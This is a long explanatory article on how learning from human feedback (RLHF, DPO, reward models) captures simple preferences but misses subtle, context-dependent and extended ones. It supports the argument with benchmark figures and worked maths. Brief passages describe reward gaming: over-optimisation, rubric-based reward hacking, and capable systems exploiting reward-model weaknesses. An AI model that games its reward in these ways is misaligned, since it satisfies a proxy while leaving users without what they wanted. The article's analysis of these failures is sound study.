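# Which human preferences learning from feedback captures, and which it misses

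## How human feedback becomes a training signal

Learning from human feedback is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Usually, a person (the rater) reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then train the AI system to produce answers that this model scores highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is a large part of why chatbots answer questions politely and to the point, while the raw language models underneath simply continue whatever text they receive. The process captures some preferences almost intact but weakens, reverses or misses others, in large part because of how it works.

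Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number for how well the system has done, but for most of what people want from a household robot or a writing assistant, nobody knows how to define that number. Demonstrations help only partly, because people often cannot demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. Another approach is to infer what the machine should aim for from comparisons between its behaviours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, gives as a core intuition behind the method that people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

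### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user, Ana, asks a chatbot for a note declining a dinner invitation, and it writes two drafts. In draft A, she thanks the hosts and says she is sorry she can't come; in draft B, she says only that she isn't coming. A rater, usually a stranger who knows nothing about Ana beyond her request, marks A as better. In many interfaces, the rater also records how much better A is on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers commonly discard that rating and keep only which draft the rater preferred.

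*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for fine-tuning and then ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine outputs at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it produces a single number for any prompt and answer.

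A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the numbers to the choices. Write r(A) for the score of draft A and r(B) for that of draft B. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

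Training starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

When the model scores draft A 1 point above draft B, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. Each comparison also pushes the gap between the scores towards the rater's choice. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the other choice, which is 0.27 when the rater picks A and 0.73 when the rater picks B. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, their 73 pushes of 0.27 balance the 27 opposing pushes of 0.73, and the gap settles at 1.

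The gap records how often people pick A over B, not how much better A is. A difference that everybody notices but hardly anyone cares about produces a larger gap than one that matters a great deal to the few who notice it.

The scores are also purely relative. Adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, so a score alone doesn't show that an answer is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer shown may be wrong.

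### From a score to a trained system

From here on the reward model stands in for the raters. Developers let the system answer fresh prompts (InstructGPT's final stage used 31,000, with no human labels at all), score each answer, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable. They add a penalty for straying from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

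Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the system in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that raters compared. Without the penalty, the system finds answers that score well but that people dislike, a problem called over-optimisation.

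This objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal system gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the two drafts were equally likely at the start and r is 1 higher for A. With β = 1, the ideal system writes A 73% of the time, which matches the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so the system almost always writes A even though more than a quarter of raters did not prefer it.

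Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the exact solution round: if the ideal system follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the system. An answer's implied score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the system in training and its probability under the frozen copy, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone and cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. Putting this into the loss above gives

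$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and does so more strongly when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarization, dialogue and sentiment control, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that it performed as well as RLHF or better. DPO is simpler than RLHF but uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it can't learn preferences that the formula can't express.

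### Who gives the feedback in 2026

Comparisons still come from paid annotators, but also from users, when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side or a thumbs-up button, and from AI models that judge in people's place. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements used to train the latest models is not public. NVIDIA has been fairly open about *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), whose reward model learned from a set of annotators' comparisons, a portion of about 140,000 votes that users cast on Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots), and synthetic safety examples.

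Some developers now use a generative reward model as the judge. This is a language model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. Other developers give an AI grader a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts the criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls to avoid. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but the system still learns to pass the rubric as the grader applies it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this can differ from doing what the rubric's writer intended.

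Large parts of training no longer depend on anyone's preference. In mathematics and coding, a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run tests on it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and others call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports using rules and test cases wherever a task is easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model with rubrics and a generative reward model, and it says it needed only a small, varied set of human annotations.

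NVIDIA also trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) in a long stage with verifiable rewards, covering software engineering, search, mathematics and many other areas, but still used RLHF with a generative reward model to train its conversational ability. The developers warn that as systems grow more capable, they exploit weaknesses in the reward model more often, especially when the reward model is smaller than the system being trained.

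Training therefore relies less on human preference for tasks that have an answer key. It still relies on human preference for questions without one. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives as examples which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. Most of what Ana wants is of this kind.

### Five things Ana wants

Ana wants polite answers. This preference is simple because a rater can judge it from the output alone and it varies little between situations. Someone who has never met Ana can apply it on her behalf, and nearly everyone who compares the two notes will choose the same one.

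She also wants short answers when she is in a hurry, but on a Sunday evening she would rather have the full explanation. Such a preference is context-dependent, meaning that which of two outputs is better depends on the person, the purpose or the circumstances.

Her father has died, and she asks for help with a eulogy that sounds like him. Two drafts may be equally warm and equally fluent while only one has the dry turn of phrase he would have used. Ana hears it at once, but she could probably not write an instruction that would produce it. Her preference is subtle: it turns on small differences between outputs that are hard to detect or describe. (The categories overlap. This one is context-dependent as well, since another family would want another voice.)

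Suppose a user is thinking of leaving her job and wants advice that she will still endorse in a year. This is an extended preference, one about how things go over a long period, and a rater can't tell from a single output whether the system has met it. A rater who compares two pieces of advice can only say which sounds wiser at the time.

Finally, Ana has never considered whether an AI should speak to her in her dead father's voice, so she has no preference about it yet. The situation is also unlike those in which raters gave their feedback. If an app asked her which of two such messages she liked better, she would most likely click on one, and that click would look the same in the data as her choice of the polite note.

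### What the method assumes

Fitting scores to choices assumes that people's preferences are stable and mutually consistent, and that one number can express them. Researchers have known for years that all three assumptions fail. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) compiled the early catalogue of such failures in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the trained system. They also separated tractable problems, which better practice could address, from fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF, though they acknowledge that the distinction isn't sharp. One problem they consider fundamental is that even one person's values are difficult to capture in a reward function, because what people want depends on context and changes over time.

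There are some direct but small measurements of how stable people's preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then excluded the "slightly better" judgements when testing models.

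*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined why people contradict themselves, using cases from a dataset called PRISM in which the same person gave identical exchanges different scores. In 57% of these cases, there was nothing to have a stable preference about, such as a greeting in reply to "Hello". In another 32% (14 cases), several legitimate standards conflicted, and the person seems to have formed a preference on the spot. These cases seem much like the example of Ana and her father's voice.

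Scores are numbers, so if A outscores B and B outscores C, A must outscore C. Raters' combined preferences may not be consistent in this way. Suppose three raters rank three answers, one as A, B, C, the next as B, C, A, and the last as C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows for reward models in general. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, which amounts to indifference, even though every rater had a definite order.

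According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a single person's preferences can also form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when a different quality decides each comparison. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that does not require consistent preferences. It learns the probability of each pairwise choice directly, without scores, and looks for a system whose answers would not lose to any rival's more than half the time. The method does not address clicks that never expressed a preference.

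The assumption that a single number is enough is perhaps the boldest of the three. Lambert notes that this number combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with influences such as the rater's culture and the screen layout. The same score also has to represent raters who disagree with one another. Because it is based on how often answers win comparisons, it can rank them in the wrong order even when all raters want the same thing. In an example from Casper and colleagues, type A answers are always worth 1 to the rater. Type B answers are worth 10 when the rater notices their merit, which happens 40% of the time, and seem worth nothing otherwise. A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although B is worth four times as much on average, even by the rater's own valuations.

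## What reward models judge well and what they judge badly

The method's first well-known success was teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, so a person watched pairs of clips a second or two long and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

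In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones. In 2022, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In all three tasks, the screen showed raters nearly everything they needed to make the judgement. They could see in a clip whether the robot went over backwards, check a summary against the post, and easily spot an answer that ignored the instruction. Who the rater was also mattered little. These were mostly simple preferences, so success in learning them is weak evidence about learning any other kind.

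### How a benchmark tests a reward model

A reward-model benchmark is a set of prompts with answers that somebody has labeled better or worse. The reward model scores each answer without access to the labels, and it is correct on a prompt if it gives the better answer the highest score. With two answers per prompt, random guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

The most widely used early benchmark was *RewardBench* (2024). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes the four categories of its 2,985 items. Chat items pair a good answer with a bad one, and hard chat items pair a great answer with a good one. Safety items pair a refusal of an unsafe request with compliance, and reasoning items pair correct mathematics or code with incorrect versions. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that scores were close to the maximum by March 2026.

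*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Models that led on the original benchmark scored 20 or more points lower on the new one.

The benchmark has six categories:

- Factuality items test whether the reward model can detect false statements.
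- Precise instruction items add a constraint such as answering without the letter u.
- Mathematics items range from school physics to university calculus.
- Safety items test whether it can tell when an AI system should comply and when it should refuse.
- Focus items set an answer to the user's question against answers to slightly altered versions of it.
- Ties items have several equally good answers, as when the user asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should put every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green.

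### Near the ceiling and far from it

Malik and colleagues list results for 21 leading models released up to mid-2025. The models score near the maximum on safety and focus, with medians of 92.2% and 94.2%, and none scores below 88% on safety. The median is lower for factuality (76.2%) and mathematics (70.5%), and only 45.0% for following precise instructions.

That last figure suggests that feedback only partly teaches systems to do what people ask. Reward models can detect when an answer strays from the question, but they often miss a single forbidden letter in an otherwise good answer. A short program can check such a constraint without any judgment of taste, and Malik and colleagues used programs to mark these items. This is a good reason to use programs for such checks during training too, as developers increasingly do.

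Strengths and weaknesses also depend on the kind of judge. Malik and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, as a judge. It scored 89.8% on mathematics, 12 points above the specialised reward model that did best overall, but 80.5% on focus, 18 points below that model.

The top overall score has barely risen since 2025. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* reported 85.0% for its own system, compared with 84.1% for the 2025 leader.

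RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer regardless of how it looks. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, describe its construction. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Every right answer and every wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

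- Easy: the right answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one.

A reward model that judged content alone would do equally well on all three. Among the 17 published models that Wang and colleagues list, the median score is 91.5% on Easy, 78.0% on Normal and 56.9% on Hard. Four of them score below 50% on Hard, which is worse than chance.

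The damage is very uneven across subjects. Wang and colleagues broke down the results of a reward model that they built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. On the Hard comparisons, it still recognised 96.7% of justified refusals. In mathematics, it chose the right answer in 89.9% of Easy comparisons and 17.8% of Hard ones. When the styles matched, it scored 60.7% on mathematics and 51.8% on code, so with the styling out of the way it could barely tell working code from broken code. (These figures come from a single training run of one model, and the exact values would probably shift in another.)

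Better training data seems able to fix much of this. A reward model that the developer Skywork built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, scored 49.3% on Hard. A later one on the same base, trained with a set of 40 million comparisons, scored 93.5% by Skywork's own measurements. Reward models that output only a score can evidently learn to disregard style, at least where there is a right answer.

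Questions in these benchmarks nearly always have a right answer. Malik and colleagues chose them that way because benchmarks based on people's preferences turn subjective choices into targets. In the safety category, they were cautious wherever users might disagree about what a model should do, so the 92% on safety is mostly a score on clear cases. Reward models do well on these benchmarks and are improving, but the results don't show how well they judge something like a eulogy, which has no single right answer.

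### Creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) tries to measure preferences between texts that are both free of errors. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. They cover 51 categories of writing, including advertising copy, eulogies and science fiction.

Two creative-writing teachers drafted the assignments, and a language model expanded their drafts into full prompts. One prompt was for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, which is now used as a cupboard and still has an old shopping list on the door. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or obvious violations of the prompt.

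Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, judged the rest after eight hours of training. They scored each text from 0 to 3, where 1 means formulaic, 2 means competent but predictable, and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and a check found no confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

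The researchers tested four score-only reward models and three generative ones, each in both languages. They also tested 14 general-purpose language models as zero-shot judges, asking them to choose between the texts in each pair without any training for the task. The score-only models averaged 52.7% accuracy and the zero-shot judges 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best generative reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% in English.

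*Beyond Correctness* concludes that reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging subjective quality may require a model that reasons before it scores. But the comparison of 52.7% with 81.8% is between the average for score-only models and the best single result from a generative model. The six generative results (three models in two languages) average about 64.5%, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 12. Two generative models of the same size, built on different base models, differ by 25 points in English. The best score-only model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, matching a generative model twice its size.

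The published results also seem to contain an error. The English rows for two score-only models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have the same average, 46.8%, and match in every genre but one, where they differ by one point. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match this closely by chance. If one row is a faulty copy, we can't recover the true result from the table. Removing the suspected duplicate changes the score-only average only slightly, to 53.5%. AceMath is also an odd choice, since its developers built it to judge mathematics.

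The paper also describes the score-only results as statistically indistinguishable from chance, which is fair for the average but not for every model. Over 1,200 pairs, random guessing would score between about 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, and one model's 62.6% is far outside that range.

Some of the most extreme scores come from very few texts. One model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%, which the paper treats as a sign of severe instability. Nearly all the results for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it contains only 11 pairs. If so, the first model judged two pairs correctly and the second judged nine.

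The texts are also only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer (about 960 and 790). Reward models often favour longer answers, so this mismatch should have helped them, which makes the poor score-only results more striking. The mismatch also makes it unclear how much of the 81.8% reflects an ability to recognise good prose.

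These caveats weaken the main finding but don't overturn it. Six of the seven reward models scored no higher than 62.6% in either language, on pairs where trained readers saw a large difference. In English, the preferred texts scored 2.9 on average, close to publishable, and the rejected ones 1.6. *Beyond Correctness* doesn't report how often a new human reader would agree with the annotators, so the highest achievable score is unknown, but it is presumably well above 53%.

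Reasoning alone doesn't explain the best result. Among the zero-shot judges, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not, scored 68.7%. RM-R1 combines reasoning with training on preferences, and writing out reasons may help such a model use what it has already learned about prose. The benchmark includes only three generative models, all from one family, so its results can't show which of the two matters.

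### Long documents

Most benchmark answers are short. The average in RewardBench 2 is 312 tokens (words or pieces of words), but a research report can run to many thousands. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, a benchmark of 1,944 items with outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. It covers research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews, long chains of reasoning and a sample of the pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. All the reference judgements come from experts.

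Chen and colleagues tested general-purpose language models as judges, not score-only reward models. They gave each judge the output alone, or added a rubric, a reference such as a model answer, or both. Across all 32 combinations of model and setting, accuracy averaged 56.4%, and the best combination reached 67.4%. Chance is only roughly 50%, because some items allow ties and the researchers counted refusals and crashes as errors.

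How much a reference or rubric helped judges depended on the task. When judges had to decide whether a long chain of reasoning ended in the right answer, a reference raised their accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. On one set of research reports, a rubric raised it from 54.8% to 70.8%. On creative writing, a rubric barely changed the average across the eight judges, which went from 57.7% to 57.8%. A rubric helps when someone can say beforehand what a good output contains, which is rarely possible with subtle preferences.

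These results also update the creative-writing figures, but they aren't independent evidence because the pairs come from the same source. Without a rubric, the newer judges, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, scored between 51% and 64%, so a year of general progress had not solved the problem. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdict on 78.7% of the creative pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 10.6%, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini was mostly choosing by position.

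In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report had about 12,000 tokens, mostly on software syntax and general background, with only a few sentences on orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. But accuracy fell as documents grew longer in only three of the six datasets, so length itself is not consistently the problem.

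### When people disagree

A low score can also mean that there was no shared preference to learn. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song et al., 2025) analysed 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday questions that need no technical accuracy. Users picked a winner in 78.8% of cases, but when two other people reviewed a sample of 50, they found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

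Seven reward models predicted these votes with an accuracy of 60% to 69%, and models that did better on benchmarks with right answers were only slightly better at predicting the votes. The strongest of the seven on RewardBench 2 led the weakest by 25 points there (84.1% to 59.0%), but by only about 6 points on the Arena votes (68.7% to 62.3%). Jia and colleagues also had a language model suggest reasons for preferring each answer. As a group, the reasons favouring winners looked no different from those favouring losers, because some voters wanted detail and others wanted brevity.

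Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, measured disagreement using two datasets in which several people judged the same material. In one, MultiPref, annotators preferred different answers in 45.6% of pairs. Annotators agreed completely in 87.1% of cases on the narrower question of which answer was less harmful. Reward models mostly succeed at judging safety, where people mostly agree.

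Correctness does not fit this pattern. In the other dataset, HelpSteer2, annotators disagreed about correctness almost as often as about helpfulness, even though most questions of correctness presumably have an answer. They rated answers from 0 to 4, and their ratings differed by at least two points in 42.0% of cases for correctness and 43.5% for helpfulness. This disagreement doesn't show up in benchmarks because their answer keys come from programs, proofs and repeated checking, while reward models are often trained only on raters' opinions.

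Disagreement limits how accurately a reward model can predict preferences. When people repeated their own comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they agreed with themselves only 68.0% of the time. A reward model that correctly predicts a stranger's single vote 68.7% of the time may be close to the best anyone could do from the text alone, though the comparison is loose because the data are different. Disagreement can't explain the creative-writing results in the same way, because at least two of three trained annotators agreed on every pair.

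### The measurements side by side

The table summarizes these results. Guessing would score 25% with four answers and 50% with two, so the last column rescales the typical result to make chance 0% and a perfect score 100%. For precise instructions, this gives (45.0 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 27%. The typical result is the median model's score for RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and the Arena votes, and the average score for creative writing and long documents. The table omits the ties category because its score is not a plain accuracy. It also omits extended preferences and preferences about novel situations because none of these benchmarks covers them.

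| What the model has to judge | Test | Typical | Best | Chance | Way from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer stays on the question | RewardBench 2, focus | 94.2% | 98.4% | 25% | 92% |
| When to comply and when to refuse | RewardBench 2, safety | 92.2% | 96.9% | 25% | 90% |
| Factual accuracy | RewardBench 2, factuality | 76.2% | 87.2% | 25% | 68% |
| Mathematics | RewardBench 2, mathematics | 70.5% | 89.8% | 25% | 61% |
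| The right answer, both in the same style | RM-Bench, Normal | 78.0% | 96.9% | 50% | 56% |
| Creative writing, generative reward models | WritingPreferenceBench | 64.5% | 81.8% | 50% | 29% |
| Precise instructions | RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 45.0% | 66.3% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyday subjective questions | Arena votes | 62.3% | 68.7% | 50% | 25% |
| The right answer, when the wrong one is longer or more formatted | RM-Bench, Hard | 56.9% | 93.5% | 50% | 14% |
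| Long documents, language-model judges | LongJudgeBench | 56.4% | 67.4% | about 50% | about 13% |
| Creative writing, zero-shot judges | WritingPreferenceBench | 53.9% | 68.7% | 50% | 8% |
| Creative writing, score-only reward models | WritingPreferenceBench | 52.7% | 62.6% | 50% | 5% |

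## Why conspicuous differences are learned before subtle ones

Reward models judge refusals much better than creative writing, probably in part because training favours large differences over small ones. Suppose every rater who compares two eulogies picks the one that sounds like Ana's father. If the drafts also differ in some more conspicuous way, the reward model will mostly learn that other difference.

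### How each comparison moves the weights

A reward model first turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, the features f. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r = w \cdot f$$

Write Δf for the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The gap between the two scores is then w·Δf, and each comparison changes the weights by

$$\eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot \Delta f)\big)\,\Delta f$$

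where η is a small step size. The factor in brackets is, as before, the probability that the model gave to the other choice. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to predict the rater. The other factor, Δf, divides the push among the weights. If the answers differ by 4 on one feature and by 1 on another, the first weight moves four times as far. The score then multiplies that weight by the same difference of 4, so the first feature adds 16 times as much to the gap as the second.

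In practice, training usually changes the lower layers too. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general case, in which the factor in brackets stays the same and Δf becomes the difference in how strongly the two scores respond to each model parameter.

Suppose half the pairs of eulogies differ only in warmth, by 4, and the other half differ only in how well they capture the father's voice, by 1. The model learns both preferences, but voice takes 16 times as many steps. When the model gives the warmer draft a 95% probability of being preferred, it gives the draft in his voice only 64%. If voice also came up in only a tenth as many pairs as warmth, it would take 160 times as long to learn. Longer training would eventually close the gap.

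Now suppose the preferred draft is always both warmer and closer to his voice. Both weights grow together, and warmth always accounts for sixteen seventeenths of the gap. When the model reaches 95% on these pairs, the gap is about 3, with 2.82 from warmth and 0.18 from voice. The push has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, so learning has almost stopped. If two drafts are equally warm, the model prefers the one in his voice with a probability of just 54%. If the draft in his voice is the cooler one, the probability falls to 7%. Training until the model reaches 99.8% on the original pairs takes about 18 times as many steps and raises the 54% only to 59%.

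A model learns a difference earlier when that difference is larger in its features, which come mainly from the underlying language model. This happens even when, as in this example, nobody made a mistake or cared more about warmth. A difference that people notice at once, as Ana notices her father's voice, may be small in those features. A forbidden letter is obvious to anyone who looks for it, but it probably changes the features of a long answer very little. This may be one reason reward models do so badly on precise instructions.

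Neural networks show a related tendency, called simplicity bias, when all their layers learn together. They often learn the simplest rule that fits the training data and make little use of more complicated rules that would fit as well. For example, a network trained to recognise cows from photographs taken in meadows may learn to recognise grass instead. It would then seem to work on other photographs of cows in meadows but fail on one of a cow on a beach.

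### Which behaviours DPO learns first

The same thing happens in DPO. Im and Li (2024) studied it in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, using statements that Anthropic had collected to test language models for personas, such as agreeableness or belief in a particular ethical theory. Each persona has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. They asked a model whether it would say a given statement, and used DPO to make it prefer "Yes" for the statements that fit and "No" for the others.

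The model represents each statement as a list of numbers. Their central quantity, distinguishability, is the distance between the average list for statements that fit a trait or view and the average for those that don't. For agreeableness, the two groups lie well apart, since one praises kindness and respect while the other describes enjoying arguments. The groups overlap much more for total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

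Im and Li first trained only the last layer of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on each of five behaviours separately. The loss fell faster for more distinguishable behaviours. It fell fastest for "subscribes to Buddhism" and slowest for "subscribes to average utilitarianism".

They also worked out what happens when one model has to learn several behaviours at once. For behaviour i, let b_i be the average representation of the statements that fit minus the average of those that don't. At the start of DPO the model is identical to its frozen copy, so every example pushes with the same strength, and the first update points along the mean of all the b_i, written b̄. How much this update helps behaviour i depends on how long b_i is and how far it points the same way:

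$$P_i = \frac{\bar{b} \cdot b_i}{\|\bar{b}\|\,\|b_*\|}$$

Im and Li call P_i the priority of the behaviour, and b_* is the longest of the b_i. Suppose a conspicuous behaviour has b₁ = (4, 0) and a subtle one has b₂ = (0, 1). Their mean is (2, 0.5), with length 2.06. Its dot products with b₁ and b₂ are 8 and 0.5, and dividing each by 2.06 × 4 gives priorities of 0.97 and 0.06. A 4 to 1 ratio in distinguishability becomes 16 to 1 in the first update, as it did for warmth and voice.

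The formula also covers conflicting preferences. If the subtle behaviour's vector still has length 1 but points partly away from the conspicuous one, as with b₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), its priority is −0.10 and the first update makes the model worse at it. For example, if raters usually reward warmth, training could at first make the model worse at showing restraint in a eulogy.

The paper's first theorem is weaker support for all this than it may seem. With high probability, the last layer's weights W after t steps satisfy

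$$\|W(t) - W(0)\| \le 6\,\beta'\,\eta\,t\,d^{\,\Delta - 1/2}$$

where d is the number of features, d^Δ is the distinguishability and β′ is β multiplied by √d. The formula sets an upper limit on how far the weights can move, and the limit is higher for more distinguishable behaviours. An upper limit doesn't show that anything comes close to it. A second theorem does give a minimum. If the statements within each group vary little, the boundary between "Yes" and "No" turns towards a near-ideal position at a rate at least proportional to distinguishability, though only for a limited number of steps. The claim that conspicuous behaviours come first rests on this result and on the experiments.

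Both theorems concern only the last layer, but Im and Li found the same effect when they trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B. The more distinguishable behaviours again improved faster, on both the training statements and new ones. The same happened with Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. They trained for one pass through the data, which they describe as in line with standard practice. A behaviour that is learned slowly may not be fully learned in so short a run.

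Priority also affected how quickly behaviours improved in joint training. "Risk seeking" and "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that", which have very different priorities, improved at clearly different rates, while "desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam", which have similar priorities, improved at almost the same rate.

The persona task differs considerably from ordinary feedback because nobody compared two answers. The label of each statement determined whether "Yes" or "No" was right. Distinguishability therefore depended on the statements in the prompt, whereas with two eulogies it depends on the answers. Still, the experiments show that the order of learning can follow the geometry of a model's representations, regardless of which behaviour matters more.

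Preferences that are learned quickly are also easy to reverse. DPO moves the two groups of statements further apart, so a model trained with DPO learns the opposite labels faster than the base model. When Im and Li repeated this with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, training on reversed labels undid most of the model's learned preference for the better answers within the first 100 steps.

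### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for signs of the effect in real human comparisons. They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM, whose answers come from 21 language models, and 137,000 from the Community Alignment dataset, whose answers all come from one model.

For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on overlapping subsets, so that every pair of answers was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. They then compared the average probability the two groups gave to the answer the person had chosen. If the average is 95% for models trained on the pair and 90% for the others, the models have learned a rule that covers the pair. If it is 90% and 30%, the models trained on the pair have memorised it as an exception. To find out which pairs needed memorising,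 the researchers measured 84 features of each answer, including length, politeness and emotional tone, and related the differences between the answers in each pair to these results.

The reward models predicted unseen choices well when the person had preferred the longer or more complex answer, or the one that complied with the request. When the person had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models often predicted the choice correctly only if that pair had been in their training data. In PRISM, the most strongly memorised pairs were typically those in which the chosen answer was brief, sometimes a single word. This fits the derivation well. Once length explains most comparisons, the exceptions are the pairs that still strongly affect training, and the models seem to memorise them individually without learning when a short answer is better.

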